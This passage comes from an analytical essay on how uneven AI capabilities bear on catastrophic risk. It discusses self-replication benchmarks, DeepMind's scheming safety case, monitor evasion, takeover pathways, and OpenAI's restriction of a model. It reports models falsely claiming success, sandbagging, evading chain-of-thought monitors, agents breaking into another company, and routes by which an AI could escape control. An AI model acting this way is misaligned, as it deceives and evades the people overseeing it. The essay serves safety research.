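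Anterola and colleagues require the lower end of a confidence interval to be above zero so that a single lucky run can't determine the result. But with the type of interval they chose, the lower end is above zero whenever a model finishes even once, so a single lucky run still can. That may not matter much, because one success proves that the model can do it, and for a danger threshold it seems better to react too early than too late.

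The same formula applies to biological attacks, which have six stages. At some stages the main barrier is information, while others require materials, equipment or hands-on skill. AI systems have already reached the top of some tests of the informational part, but the product of the stage probabilities stays small if the physical stages remain very unlikely to succeed. This bottleneck protects somewhat less than the product suggests, because an attacker has alternative routes through two of the stages, and a low probability for one route would understate the chance of getting through.

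Nobody has the data to turn this chain model into a threshold. Sophisticated biological attacks are so rare that researchers can't observe the number of attempts, the success rate or the harm per success. Experts can estimate the chance that a hypothetical attacker would complete a given stage, but there are too few real attacks to check those estimates against. Anterola and colleagues found no biological test that covered the whole chain, still had room for higher scores and had been validated by more than one company. They also found no published set of expert estimates that covers every stage and that different companies accept.

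Anthropic came closest to testing the whole chain in a series of trials that measured how much its models help experts with a written plan. The ratio of scores with help to scores without it rose from 1.82 for Claude Opus 4 to 1.97 for Opus 4.5, just below the level of 2 that Anthropic had set as a warning sign. Opus 4.6 was slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5. The trials were small and Anthropic gave no margins of error, so both the rise and the fall could be noise. The models may also have performed worse because they recognised that they were being tested.

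Anterola and colleagues describe what a threshold should look like without setting one. It would, for instance, require AI to at least double the estimated chance of success, with the improvement concentrated at the bottleneck stages. They exclude gains at the informational stages because they think those stages are already saturated, so gains there can't raise the overall chance of success.

This is closer to a strict minimum than to the paper's own formula, which is a product. Doubling the success rate of any stage doubles the product, even if the bottleneck is elsewhere. The paper is right that a stage near certainty has no room left to improve, but it counts two stages as saturated and reports elsewhere that models are still improving on tests of one of them. A large gain there could double the risk without reaching the proposed threshold. The risk might still be tiny in absolute terms,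 which is perhaps what the paper means, but a threshold stated as a ratio doesn't measure absolute risk.

They also warn against relying on the bottleneck for long, because automated laboratories and AI tools for biological design are beginning to reduce the need for hands-on skill. They call the protection "a monitored, time-limited assumption rather than a standing fact".

### RepliBench and the parts of self-replication

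The UK AI Security Institute's *RepliBench* (2025) tests the separate abilities behind a single threat. The threat is autonomous replication, in which an AI system makes copies of itself that can spread across the internet. Researchers at the institute worked backwards from this outcome, using a version of fault tree analysis, an engineering method for tracing a failure to its causes. They concluded that an AI system would need four abilities:

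- obtaining its own weights, the numbers that make up the trained model
- setting up working copies on other computers
- getting money or computing power to run them
- keeping the copies going without people regaining control

The institute divided these abilities into 20 groups of tasks and tested seven leading models of the time. The best model scored above 50% on 15 groups, and on nine when the institute used only the hardest versions of the tasks. Models did well at tasks such as using computing providers' websites. They did badly at keeping copies running and getting past realistic protections on the weights, and they completely failed an identity check like those banks use.

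The institute concludes that a model that can't do all of the tasks probably can't replicate by itself, but that one that can do them all still might not manage the whole sequence, since each task is a simplified version of one part. The benchmark is therefore better evidence that a model is safe than that it's dangerous. This suits a developer who wants to argue that a model is safe because it lacks one of the abilities, as long as all four are necessary.

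Even failure is hard to interpret. Some models did nothing and then claimed to have finished the task. Others identified the test as a simulation and refused to continue, or skipped parts that seemed unethical. A model that refuses a task during a test may still be able to do it, so counting refusals as failures could make the model look less capable than it is.

The scoring method also matters, because each score gives the chance of at least one success in ten attempts. If the attempts are independent, a score of 50% means a success rate of about 7% per attempt. A system with this rate at each of four necessary steps would complete the chain about once in 16 if it could try each step ten times, but about once in 50,000 if the first failure ended the whole attempt. Real replication would probably lie in between, since a failed attempt to open an account has few consequences, while a failed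 attempt to copy well-guarded weights may alert the developer.

Defenders can strengthen a weak link without changing the AI system. If they notice a failed attempt and respond to it, they can limit a step that allowed many tries to only one.

Later results show fast progress. In the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025), the best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time on 11 of the 20 groups of tasks. By summer 2025, two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. These averages can rise a lot while the weakest ability hardly improves. The strongest models were good at the early stages, such as getting money and computing power, but still weak at the later stages of installing copies and keeping them running. On a weakest-link view, the later stages matter most, so the average makes the models look closer to replication than they were.

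Models have improved a lot since then, and researchers have started to test the whole sequence. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026), agents had to break into a server and set up a working copy of a model there. However, the agents based on Claude and GPT models copied the weights of an openly available model instead of their own.

### DeepMind's argument from a missing capability

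Google DeepMind has used the weakest-link argument to assess the risk of scheming, in which an AI system knowingly and secretly pursues goals that its developer didn't intend. Phuong, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness*, present tests of two abilities that they consider necessary for successful scheming. Stealth is the ability to reason about oversight and get around it. Situational awareness is the ability to reason about oneself and the setting in which one is operating. The argument, which they first published in 2025, runs as follows:

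1. To cause severe harm by scheming, an AI system needs both basic situational awareness and stealth at the level of the most skilled humans.
2. This model lacks at least one of them.
3. Therefore this model can't cause severe harm by scheming.

The conclusion follows if both premises are true. It doesn't depend on whether the model has goals that would lead it to scheme, which is a great advantage because a model's goals are much harder to test than its abilities. Phuong and colleagues conclude that a model that fails their tests is "almost certainly incapable" of causing severe harm by scheming.

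Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google's leading model in mid-2025, solved two of five stealth challenges and two of 11 situational awareness challenges. Google DeepMind described its stealth as moderate and its situational awareness as poor. The next major model, Gemini 3 Pro, solved one of four stealth challenges and three of 11 situational awareness challenges, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025). The two stealth results aren't directly comparable because the number of challenges changed.

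According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026), the model succeeded almost every time on three situational awareness challenges that no earlier model had solved consistently. Its results on the other challenges were uneven, which kept it below the company's alert threshold, and its stealth was about the same as before. If situational awareness keeps improving and stealth does not, the argument will depend on stealth alone.

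Step 2 would still be true in that case, but the evidence for it would be weaker. Suppose a model has both abilities, and each set of tests has an independent 10% chance of missing the ability it measures. A developer who clears models only when they fail both sets would wrongly clear this one 1% of the time. But the argument requires only one missing ability, so it also permits clearing a model that fails either set. A developer who followed that rule would wrongly clear this model 19% of the time.

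The tests may also all fail for the same reason, most obviously sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on a test. A model with both stealth and situational awareness could more easily recognise the tests and hide its abilities, so the tests are probably least reliable for the models that should worry people most.

In April 2026, six outside reviewers examined the argument using a method for checking safety arguments in industries where failures can kill people (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026, *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*). They found moderate support for the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro couldn't reliably do the test tasks, but only weak support for the claim that it would lack the same abilities in actual use, where it might have extra tools or remember earlier work. They also objected that Google DeepMind had offered no proof that the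 model wasn't sandbagging.

Better tests could answer at least some of these objections to step 2. Step 1 is more important for the weakest-link rule, because no test of the model can show that both abilities are necessary. A missing ability doesn't make the system safe if some pathway to severe harm needs only one of them, or neither, or if a person or another tool can supply what is missing.

Google DeepMind supports step 1 by comparing AI with its employees. Ordinary oversight has been enough to stop all but the most skilled people from sabotaging the company or taking it over. An AI system under similar oversight would therefore need to be as good at avoiding detection as the most skilled humans. Barrett and colleagues regard this as an intuitive analogy that lacks detailed threat modelling or case studies to support it. They add that AI systems can work faster than employees and produce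 more than people can realistically review. Many copies of a model can also make the same mistake at once.

### CrowdStrike and Knight Capital

Barrett and colleagues argue that severe harm doesn't require exceptional stealth, and point to two disasters that happened under ordinary oversight. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. The reviewers put the losses at $2 billion or more in the UK alone. On 1 August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty software that sent more than four million orders to the stock market in 45 minutes, and lost over $460 million. Nobody had to hide anything in either case, because the usual controls didn't catch a bad change sent through a privileged channel.

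An obvious reply is that the CrowdStrike and Knight Capital failures were accidents, while the safety case is about an AI system that causes harm deliberately and in secret. A mistake that involved no stealth can't refute a claim about what a saboteur needs.

The reply is right that an AI system without stealth or situational awareness isn't necessarily safe, since the two cases show that it could cause enormous damage by blundering. But Phuong and colleagues claim only that such a system can't cause severe harm by scheming, and that claim doesn't cover accidents.

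The cases are still relevant to the claim about saboteurs, because a control that checks a change works the same way whatever the author's motive. A faulty update that can get through testing by accident could also get through if its author had introduced the fault on purpose. The author would only need to make the sabotage look like an ordinary mistake, which takes some stealth but not necessarily the skill of the best human deceivers. This is a direct problem for the premise that people under default oversight can't cause severe harm.

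The accidents don't show how easily a saboteur could find such a change. Companies make vast numbers of changes, and very few turn into disasters. A saboteur has to know in advance which fault will go undetected and do great damage, which is harder than recognizing it in hindsight. This may require a good understanding of the company's systems, which is close to situational awareness. The examples therefore weaken the claim about stealth much more than they weaken the claim about situational awareness. An employee who deliberately caused a disaster without being especially good at hiding it would be better evidence, but neither example is such a case.

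How long the harm takes also matters. CrowdStrike's update did its damage before anyone could step in, so a saboteur behind it wouldn't have needed to stay hidden afterwards. But a plan to weaken a laboratory's safety research over many months would give people many chances to notice. Google DeepMind's threat modelling focuses on sabotage of code, research and decisions. Its premise seems plausible for slow sabotage of research, but much less so for a single destructive change to code.

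The strength of these examples as evidence also depends on what counts as severe. Barrett and colleagues found no definition in the safety case, so they set their own minimum for a single incident at $1 billion in losses, 100 to 1,000 deaths or thousands of casualties. The CrowdStrike outage meets it, but Knight Capital lost less than half the required amount. In other work, Google DeepMind has described severe harms as ones that "significantly harm humanity". The CrowdStrike outage might not meet that definition, which would leave no counter-example. The developer's argument would then cover only the very worst outcomes, and the developer would need another one for billion-dollar disasters.

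Finally, the people in both cases had privileged access. This limits the comparison, since an AI system that can't change important software can't repeat their mistakes. But access isn't a capability of the model, and a company can grant it at any time. Google DeepMind's safety case covers "internal deployment", but the reviewers couldn't tell whether this meant a few research teams or all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees and runs Android, Chrome and Search. A model that lacks the same ability in both settings could be harmless in the first and dangerous in the second.

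Step 1 is more defensible if the required level of stealth depends on the setting. A scheming AI system needs enough stealth to get past the controls it faces, which may be far less than top human level where one unchecked change can do great damage. The April 2026 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* already uses a lower bar of this kind to decide when to start regular risk assessments. To meet it, a model must be able to get around "basic oversight mechanisms", but it must also have situational awareness.

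## Danger for which one capability is enough

A gap in an AI system's capabilities protects people only if every route to catastrophe requires the missing skill. People who think advanced AI could be catastrophic disagree about whether every route does, and so about whether jagged capabilities are good news.

On the hopeful view, jaggedness lowers the risk, other things being equal. Taking power from humanity would be a long project in which an AI system would have to avoid detection, get money and computers, keep its hardware running and cope with people's attempts to stop it. A jagged system is worse at its weakest skills than an even system with the same average ability, so it is more likely to fail at one of these tasks and keep depending on people. Even on this view, a system that is best at coding and AI research is more worrying than one that is best at poetry, because it might use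 those skills to gain the ones it lacks.

One superhuman ability, such as hacking, persuasion or some kind of engineering, might be enough for an AI system to defeat people, even if they remain better at other things. A jagged system also has higher peaks than an even one with the same average, so it would reach a decisive ability sooner. Suppose a catastrophe requires a score of 9 out of 10 on any one of four skills. A system that improves evenly gets there when its average is 9, but one that improves at a single skill and scores zero on the rest gets there when its average is 2.25.

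Both sides may be too confident, since nobody knows which capabilities are needed together and which can substitute for one another. We may not have a list of capabilities that matches the real threats. If a skill everyone considers essential is actually optional, low scores on it are falsely reassuring. If AI systems are bad at something essential that nobody has thought to measure, they are safer than they look.

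This uncertainty matters much more for jagged systems. The even system from earlier scores 6 on every skill, while the jagged one scores 10, 9, 4 and 1. If the bar for each skill is 5, the even system is dangerous whether a catastrophe requires all four skills or just one. If the bar is 8, the even system is safe in both cases. The jagged system is safe at both bars if a catastrophe requires all four skills, and dangerous at both if it requires only one.

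### Crucial capabilities

In *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"*, the researcher Kaj Sotala (2018) gave an early version of the argument that an AI system could take over the world with only a few abilities. Superintelligence came first in the usual takeover story, but it matters there only because people assume that it includes the abilities a takeover requires. A system with those abilities and no others would be just as dangerous. Sotala calls them crucial capabilities, and gives social manipulation, cyberwarfare and biological warfare as examples.

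On Sotala's view, a system only has to be superhuman on the dimensions of intelligence that matter to be dangerous. This view also answers a common objection to worrying about superintelligence, that no system will be superhuman on every dimension. In the book chapter, *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk*, Sotala adds that crucial capabilities could emerge at any point between narrow AI and full superintelligence.

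How much of a capability is enough to be dangerous depends on the defences against it. Sotala also points out that a person of ordinary intelligence could start a world war if they controlled a nuclear power's arsenal. The danger there comes more from access than from ability, as with the privileged software changes in the CrowdStrike case. This suggests that when one modest capability is enough, it is often because someone has already given the system a lot of power.

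Whether one capability is enough also depends on the size of the harm. Sotala distinguishes a decisive strategic advantage, which would allow complete world domination, from a major strategic advantage, which is enough to threaten a catastrophe with at least ten million deaths. One capability seems much more likely to be enough for a major strategic advantage. A system could conceivably kill millions of people with a single successful attack, but it would need to do many other things well to dominate the world.

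An AI system also might not wait until it was likely to succeed. Suppose two systems could each take over the world given enough time to prepare, but whichever moves first might shut out the other. A system that expects its chances to fall from 5% to 2% if it waits has a reason to act now, assuming it is willing to gamble. A weak skill that makes success unlikely therefore offers less protection than one that makes success impossible, because the system might try anyway and do enormous damage even if it fails.

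Transformer's *AI doesn't need to be general to be dangerous* predicts that, if progress stays jagged, the first society-wide risks will come from systems that are superhuman in one dangerous area and mediocre everywhere else. Its main examples are a malicious expert using a biological model to develop a new weapon, large-scale cyberattacks, and a novice getting help with a dirty bomb.

In both weapons examples, a person supplies the motive, plans the attack and does the physical work. One capability may be enough for the AI's part, but the attack as a whole still requires many. Transformer accepts that losing control of AI, by contrast, does depend on general intelligence. It may therefore be right about misuse without refuting the hopeful view of jaggedness, which is mainly about AI systems that act alone.

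Sotala's own scheme isn't a pure any-one rule either, because most of its scenarios need both a source of power and a form of autonomy. Sotala lists four main ways AI could become powerful enough: one system improving very fast, many systems doing so together, crucial capabilities, and a gradual shift of power to machines. He also lists three ways a system could gain autonomy: it could escape, its owners could release it, or it could remain officially confined while people followed all its advice. Any item from the first list can combine with any item from the second, which gives 12 short chains.

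### Why an attacker needs only one failure

Much of the intuition behind the any-one rule comes from security. Defenders of a city wall need every section to hold (the weakest-link rule), so attackers need to breach only one (the any-one rule). If a defence has 100 parts that each hold with probability 0.99 and fail independently, there is about a 63% chance that at least one will fail.

Attackers can do better still by choosing where to strike. *Move Over, Prisoner's Dilemma* analyses a game in which the defender must protect every vulnerability and the attacker must breach only one. In equilibrium, the attacker puts everything into one vulnerability picked at random, and the defender gives them all the same amount, which is also random. *Move Over, Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026) shows that the defender does as badly as if the attacker's budget were multiplied by the number of vulnerabilities.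 With a defence budget X, an attack budget Y and n vulnerabilities, the standard solution for games of this type gives

$$P(\text{all hold}) = \begin{cases} \dfrac{X}{2nY} & \text{if } X \le nY \\[2ex] 1 - \dfrac{nY}{2X} & \text{if } X > nY \end{cases}$$

With ten vulnerabilities and equal budgets, the defence succeeds 5% of the time. The defender needs ten times the attacker's budget to reach 50%, and fifty times to reach 90%. Each new vulnerability increases the budget the defender needs. *Networked Multi-Resource Defense Capabilities in a General Lotto Game* (2026) extends the analysis to defenders with several kinds of resource, and again considers attackers who concentrate on a single type of attack.

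An attacker can spend a budget on any vulnerability, but an AI system that is superb at hacking and bad at biology can't attack through biology. Only the vulnerabilities that hacking can reach therefore count towards n. This makes an attacker with uneven skills easier to defend against, if defenders know its strengths in advance. If they don't know which dangerous skill AI will develop first, they still have to prepare for all of them.

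Defenders can also make danger follow the weakest-link rule again by using layers. If any one layer is enough to stop an attack, the attacker has to beat them all. With three layers that each stop 90% of attacks and fail independently, one attack in a thousand gets through. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how the company designed its network so that breaking into one workload or supporting service doesn't by itself give access to the internet.

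The layers may well not fail independently. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, is better than its predecessor at controlling its chain of thought, the written reasoning that OpenAI's monitors read. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the model could sometimes evade internal monitors when testers told it to commit certain acts of sabotage. OpenAI also found that Astra was less likely than its predecessor to break security rules overall. But if a model can both break out of its test environment and fool the monitor, adding the monitor helps much less than multiplying the layers' failure probabilities would suggest.

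The economist Charles Jones applies the attacker's advantage to a whole economy. Production involves many steps that depend on one another, so on his account AI has to automate nearly all of them before growth takes off. But damaging just one can do great harm. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) concludes that weak links slow AI's benefits but "may actually speed up the risks". In his example, a bad actor uses an AI that is superhuman at software engineering to hack the financial system or a virology laboratory. Jones made the same point in a talk in May 2026, citing Anthropic's Mythos model and the automation of software engineering.

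Jones is right about the asymmetry, but a costly failure isn't necessarily a catastrophe. Suppose the entire economy depended on one link, with no backup, and an attacker broke it for a day. The loss would be one day's output, or about 0.3% of a year's. A two-month failure would wipe out a sixth of a year's output and probably kill many people.

The damage therefore depends on how quickly people can repair or replace the link. Conversable Economist (2026) describes the limiting part of a process as the most fragile or the hardest to replace. Sabotage would probably be catastrophic only if the link were both fragile and hard to replace. The virology laboratory is the more worrying of Jones's two examples, because an escaped virus would keep spreading after the laboratory fixed its computers.

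### Any one of several chains

Most of these arguments fit a mixed rule, in which a catastrophe can happen through any one of several pathways and each pathway is a chain of steps that must all succeed. A pathway can't be more likely to succeed than its least likely step. *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* points out that the catastrophe is at least as likely as the most likely pathway.

The same disaster can be described as a chain of required steps or as a set of alternatives. Carlsmith's model of the risk from power-seeking AI multiplies the probabilities of several conditions, but a condition such as "the system gains power" may cover many ways of gaining it. Similarly, Anterola and colleagues treat getting into a network as one step of a cyberattack, which an attacker can complete by phishing or by exploiting a software flaw. If phishing works with probability 0.4 and exploitation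 independently works with probability 0.5, the step works with probability 1 − 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7.

The chance of completing pathway j is the product of its conditional step probabilities. If the pathways are independent, putting these products into the earlier formula for alternative routes gives the chance of a catastrophe through at least one of m pathways:

$$P(\text{catastrophe}) = 1 - \prod_{j=1}^{m}\left(1 - \prod_{k=1}^{n_j} p_{jk}\right)$$

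A chain of six steps that each work with probability 0.7 succeeds 12% of the time. With ten independent chains like this, the chance that at least one succeeds is 71%. The next table repeats the calculation for other step probabilities.

| Chance of each step | One six-step chain | At least one of ten |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2% | 15% |
| 0.6 | 5% | 38% |
| 0.7 | 12% | 71% |
| 0.8 | 26% | 95% |
| 0.9 | 53% | 99.9% |

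The last column rises steeply. If an AI system's chance of success on every step rose from 0.5 to 0.8, it would go from probably failing to almost certainly succeeding on at least one chain, although its chance on any single chain would not be much more than one in four. Someone who examined the chains one at a time could reasonably call each of them unlikely to succeed and still badly underestimate the total chance.

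The formula also shows where the two views of jaggedness disagree. A capability is necessary if every pathway requires it. It is enough if at least one pathway requires nothing else that is difficult for the system or its users. Suppose all ten chains have a step that needs the same weak skill, and that this step works only 1% of the time while each of the other five still works 70% of the time. The chance of a catastrophe falls from 71% to less than 2%. If just one of the ten chains doesn't need the weak skill, the chance is 13%, almost all of it from that chain.

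Leaving a pathway off the list therefore makes AI look safer than it is, while leaving out a necessary step, such as growing a virus that a model has designed, makes it look more dangerous.

#### Correlated pathways

The 71% figure depends heavily on the pathways being independent. If all ten succeed or fail together, the chance is 12%, the same as for a single pathway. If success on one pathway makes success on another less likely, the chance can exceed 71%, because the successes overlap less. Real pathways probably fall between independence and complete overlap, since a system that is good at one kind of attack will often be good at others.

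Correlation between steps makes a system more likely to complete a whole chain, but correlation between chains makes it less likely to complete at least one of them. Suppose we don't know how capable a system is, and it is equally likely to complete every step with probability 0.9 or every step with probability 0.5. The average is still 0.7 per step, but the chance of completing one chain rises from 12% to 27%, for the same reason as with the expert and novice attackers. The chance of completing at least one of ten chains is 57%, much less than the 96% we would get if the ten chains were independent at 27% each, because an incapable system will probably fail at all of them.

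Treating pathways as independent when they share steps causes a similar error. Sotala's 12 combinations each pair one of four sources of power with one of three forms of autonomy. If, purely for illustration, each source and each form has an independent 30% chance of occurring, there is a 76% chance of at least one source and a 66% chance of at least one form, so the chance of having both is 50%. Each combination has a 9% chance, so treating the 12 as independent pathways would give 68%. Removing one source of power would lower the 50% to 43%, and removing all three forms of autonomy would lower it to zero.

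Even partial success on one pathway can make another easier, because the money or access gained can supply a difficult step. Sotala (2016), in *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios*, notes that his scenarios aren't mutually exclusive, because an AI system that had gradually acquired power might later find a way to become far more powerful. A failed attempt can make other pathways harder if it alerts people who then strengthen all their defences.

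For some purposes the correlation doesn't matter. Ten chains at 12% produce an average of about 1.2 successes whether they are independent or not. Anterola and colleagues add up expected harm across pathways, so correlation wouldn't change their total as long as the harms themselves add up. This approach suits cybercrime, where a second successful attack does about as much damage as the first. But human extinction can happen only once, so the important number there is the chance of at least one success, which could be anything from 12% upwards depending on the correlation.

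### Company thresholds and the restriction of Astra

AI companies already use the any-one rule to decide when to restrict their models. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, tracks cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement separately. A model needs extra safeguards if it reaches a high enough level in any one of them. In June 2025, OpenAI strengthened its safeguards because its models were approaching the "High" level in biology alone.

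The rule also applies within the cybersecurity category. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) gives two ways for a model to reach "Critical", the level above High. The model can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems without human help, or it can invent and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a broad goal. Either is enough, but each requires a series of difficult steps, so the definition has the same mixed structure as the formula.

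Separate triggers make sense for a company that can't rule out a pathway through any one category, but they raise the chance of a false alarm. If tests for three categories each have an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, a harmless model will trigger at least one of them 14% of the time. Separate triggers can also miss danger that comes from a combination of moderate skills. The even system, with 6 for every skill, would never cross a bar of 8, although it could follow a pathway that needed only moderate hacking, persuasion and planning.

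A policy based on capability thresholds can't trigger safeguards for a category it doesn't list. Anterola and colleagues found that Anthropic's February 2026 policy set no threshold for cyber capabilities, after an earlier version had postponed the decision. Anthropic kept testing for these capabilities, but the policy didn't commit the company to adding safeguards in response to the results.

Early tests of OpenAI's Astra, a model still in development, showed big advances in coding and cybersecurity. On 7 August 2026, the company announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability, and under its rule it paused all internal work with Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested that this might be the first public case of a leading lab slowing down a model specifically because of cyber concerns.

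The restriction came soon after a separate security failure, in which OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face. On 20 July, after discovering that agents had compromised its own research infrastructure, OpenAI temporarily shut down a service it used for training. It also paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Astra's cyber skills therefore didn't cause all of that summer's delays.

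OpenAI later published figures that partly separate the two events. In the reinforcement learning workloads it analysed, the number of GPUs (the chips that train and run AI models) allocated to Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2% in the week after 7 August. The allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the fall. It follows that Astra-class models had about a quarter of these GPUs before the restriction and about a tenth afterwards, while the total fell by only about 2%.

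The starting point was unusual because most of Astra's computing in the preceding weeks had gone to testing security improvements. The figures also cover only some of OpenAI's workloads, and one week is a short time. Still, the pattern fits reports from staff that researchers had found other uses for computing power they could no longer devote to Astra.

OpenAI acted because it couldn't rule out a capability level that it had defined in advance using its own judgement about the danger, so the episode doesn't show that hacking skill alone could cause a catastrophe. It also shows that an any-one trigger can disrupt a lot of work. Strength in one category led OpenAI to restrict the whole model, even for experiments unrelated to hacking. The company tried to limit the disruption by moving safety and alignment work to the more secure systems first, but on 18 August many workloads and its largest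 planned reinforcement learning run were still on hold. Monitoring alone added about 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covered.

OpenAI later restricted Astra's hacking capabilities instead of the whole model. Shortly before the release, Fortune (2026) reported that only a handful of partners would get the most advanced cyber capabilities. On 3 September OpenAI released Astra widely and confirmed that it was the company's first model to reach the Critical level. Users can now benefit from much more of what the model can do, but the danger depends on whether they can get around the limits on its hacking skills.

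The shift of computing power to other models also means the August restriction slowed Astra much more than it slowed OpenAI's research as a whole. That is good if the other models are safe enough to use under weaker controls. OpenAI had rated its earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, below the Critical level, but the break-in at Hugging Face, which didn't involve Astra, showed that a lower rating didn't make its models harmless.

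## Whether research is limited by an AI's weakest skill

Attackers can choose a route that suits their strengths, but researchers have less choice. To get a result that others can rely on, someone has to find a good question, design a test, run it properly and interpret the outcome. An AI system that is excellent at three of these and very bad at the fourth may contribute very little. If so, a system with uneven skills could have dangerous strengths long before it was much use for research.

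People who study work with many steps mostly agree that a weak step holds back the rest. They disagree a lot about how much.

### Research output as a product of abilities

In *On the Statistics of Individual Variations of Productivity in Research Laboratories* (1957), William Shockley tried to explain why a few scientists publish many times as much as colleagues in the same laboratory. He listed eight abilities involved in producing a paper, including thinking of a good problem, recognising a worthwhile result, knowing when to stop and write up, and learning from criticism. He proposed that output is roughly the product of all eight. Someone 50% better than a colleague at each would then produce about 26 times as much, because 1.5 to the eighth power is 25.6.

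Multiplying abilities corresponds to p = 0 on the power-mean scale, so strengths can offset any weakness except an ability of zero. If an AI system were ten times as good as a person at two of Shockley's abilities, a tenth as good at two others and equal on the rest, it would produce as much as the person.

Shockley's evidence was that publication counts in the laboratories he looked at roughly followed a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. Multiplying many independent factors would produce this shape, because the logarithm of a product is a sum, and sums of many independent factors tend towards a bell curve. This is weak support for the formula, because other processes produce a similar shape. For example, if early success brings a scientist money, assistants and famous collaborators, small differences in ability can grow into huge differences in output.

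The economist Michael Kremer applied the same idea to whole production processes in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (1993). The name refers to the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. In Kremer's model, each worker does one task, and a worker's skill is the share of the product's value that survives that task. Ten workers with a skill of 0.99 preserve 90% of the value, while ten with a skill of 0.9 preserve 35%.

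In this model, a strong skill adds the most when the other skills are also strong. Suppose two firms need two workers each, and the four available workers have skills of 0.9, 0.9, 0.5 and 0.5. Pairing workers of equal skill gives a total output of 0.81 + 0.25 = 1.06, while mixing them gives 0.45 + 0.45 = 0.9. By the same logic, better programming improves an AI system's research more if its other skills are already good.

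Kremer also assumes that a firm can't replace one excellent worker with several mediocre ones. This assumption often fails for AI, because a developer can run the same agent many times. If an agent succeeds on 25% of attempts and the attempts are independent, ten attempts produce at least one success 94% of the time. But repetition can make up for a weak skill only if someone can tell which attempts succeeded, so Kremer's assumption is much closer to the truth when checking takes a lot of work.

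### Amdahl's law

Shockley and Kremer were interested in how much people produce and how good it is. Amdahl's law is about time. The computer architect Gene Amdahl argued in 1967 that spreading part of a program across many processors can't shorten the part that has to run in sequence. If a share f of the work becomes s times faster, the whole job speeds up by

$$\text{speed-up} = \frac{1}{(1-f) + f/s}$$

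Suppose AI can do 80% of the work in a research project. If it does that part ten times faster than people, the project goes 3.6 times faster. Even if AI does its part instantly, the project goes only five times faster, because a ten-week project still has two weeks of human work left.

The maximum speed-up rises steeply as the automated share of the work approaches 100%. Automating 90% of the work allows a tenfold speed-up, and automating 95% allows a twentyfold one. An AI system could therefore gain many research skills without much visible effect, then become far more useful as it acquired the last few.

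The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Claude generated so much code at Anthropic that human review became the constraint, which the company called a textbook example of Amdahl's law. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* divides the building of a frontier model into engineering and research and counts writing code as engineering, so faster coding doesn't by itself speed up the research.

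The law also offers a way to test whether a bottleneck is as strict as it looks. In a discussion of an essay by Thomas Kwa of METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, one reader considered a case where work other than coding used to take half of researchers' time. If that other work is a strict bottleneck and nobody wastes code, faster coding can at most double the amount of code. A lab whose code output grows much more than this either has a looser bottleneck or is writing a lot of code it doesn't need, though it is much harder to tell which than to count the code.

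### Elasticity of substitution

The elasticity of substitution, σ, is the percentage change in the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by 1%. If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of computing and laboratories respond by using 2% more computing per researcher, the elasticity is 2. If laboratories can't change the ratio at all, it is zero. Inputs are complements if their elasticity is below 1 and substitutes if it is above 1.

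The elasticity determines the exponent of the power mean:

$$p = 1 - \frac{1}{\sigma}$$

An elasticity of 0 gives the weakest-link rule, 1 gives the geometric mean, and infinity gives the additive rule. No positive elasticity gives the any-one rule, so elasticities from 0 to infinity cover only part of the power-mean scale.

Amdahl's law assumes that a project needs all its tasks in fixed proportions, which is the strictest weakest-link rule. It still allows a speed-up because researchers can switch tasks. When AI takes over 80% of the work, the researchers who used to do it can help with the remaining 20%.

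The table gives the greatest possible gain in research output if AI makes 80% of equally important tasks free and unlimited. If people still do a share r of the tasks, the gain is r^(σ/(σ − 1)) when they spend the same time on those tasks as before, and r^(1/(σ − 1)) when they move their freed time to them.

| Elasticity between tasks | Exponent p | Time on remaining tasks unchanged | Freed time moves to remaining tasks |
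|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −∞ | 1 | 5 |
| 0.25 | −3 | 1.7 | 8.5 |
| 0.5 | −1 | 5 | 25 |
| 0.8 | −0.25 | 625 | 3,125 |
| 1 or more | 0 or more | no limit | no limit |

The 5 in the top right comes from Amdahl's law. The very large figures further down are upper limits that no real laboratory would get near, but they show that the claim that research has bottlenecks implies little about how much AI could help. Two people could agree that every task is necessary and that tasks are complements, and still disagree by a factor of hundreds about the size of that help.

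Charles Jones, who argued that weak links slow AI's benefits more than its risks, has tried to estimate how much they slow economic growth. In the model from Jones and Tonetti's *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), machines and people are perfect substitutes within each task, so whichever is cheaper does the work. Across tasks, the elasticity of substitution is below 1, so even infinite output of some tasks leaves total production finite.

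They estimate that if the set of automated tasks had stayed as it was in 1950 while machines kept improving at their actual pace, American businesses would have lost about 87% of their growth in total factor productivity up to 2023. (Total factor productivity is the part of output that more workers and capital don't explain.) Most of the benefit came from using machines for new tasks, which suggests that improving a jagged AI system's weak skills may be worth more than improving its strong ones.

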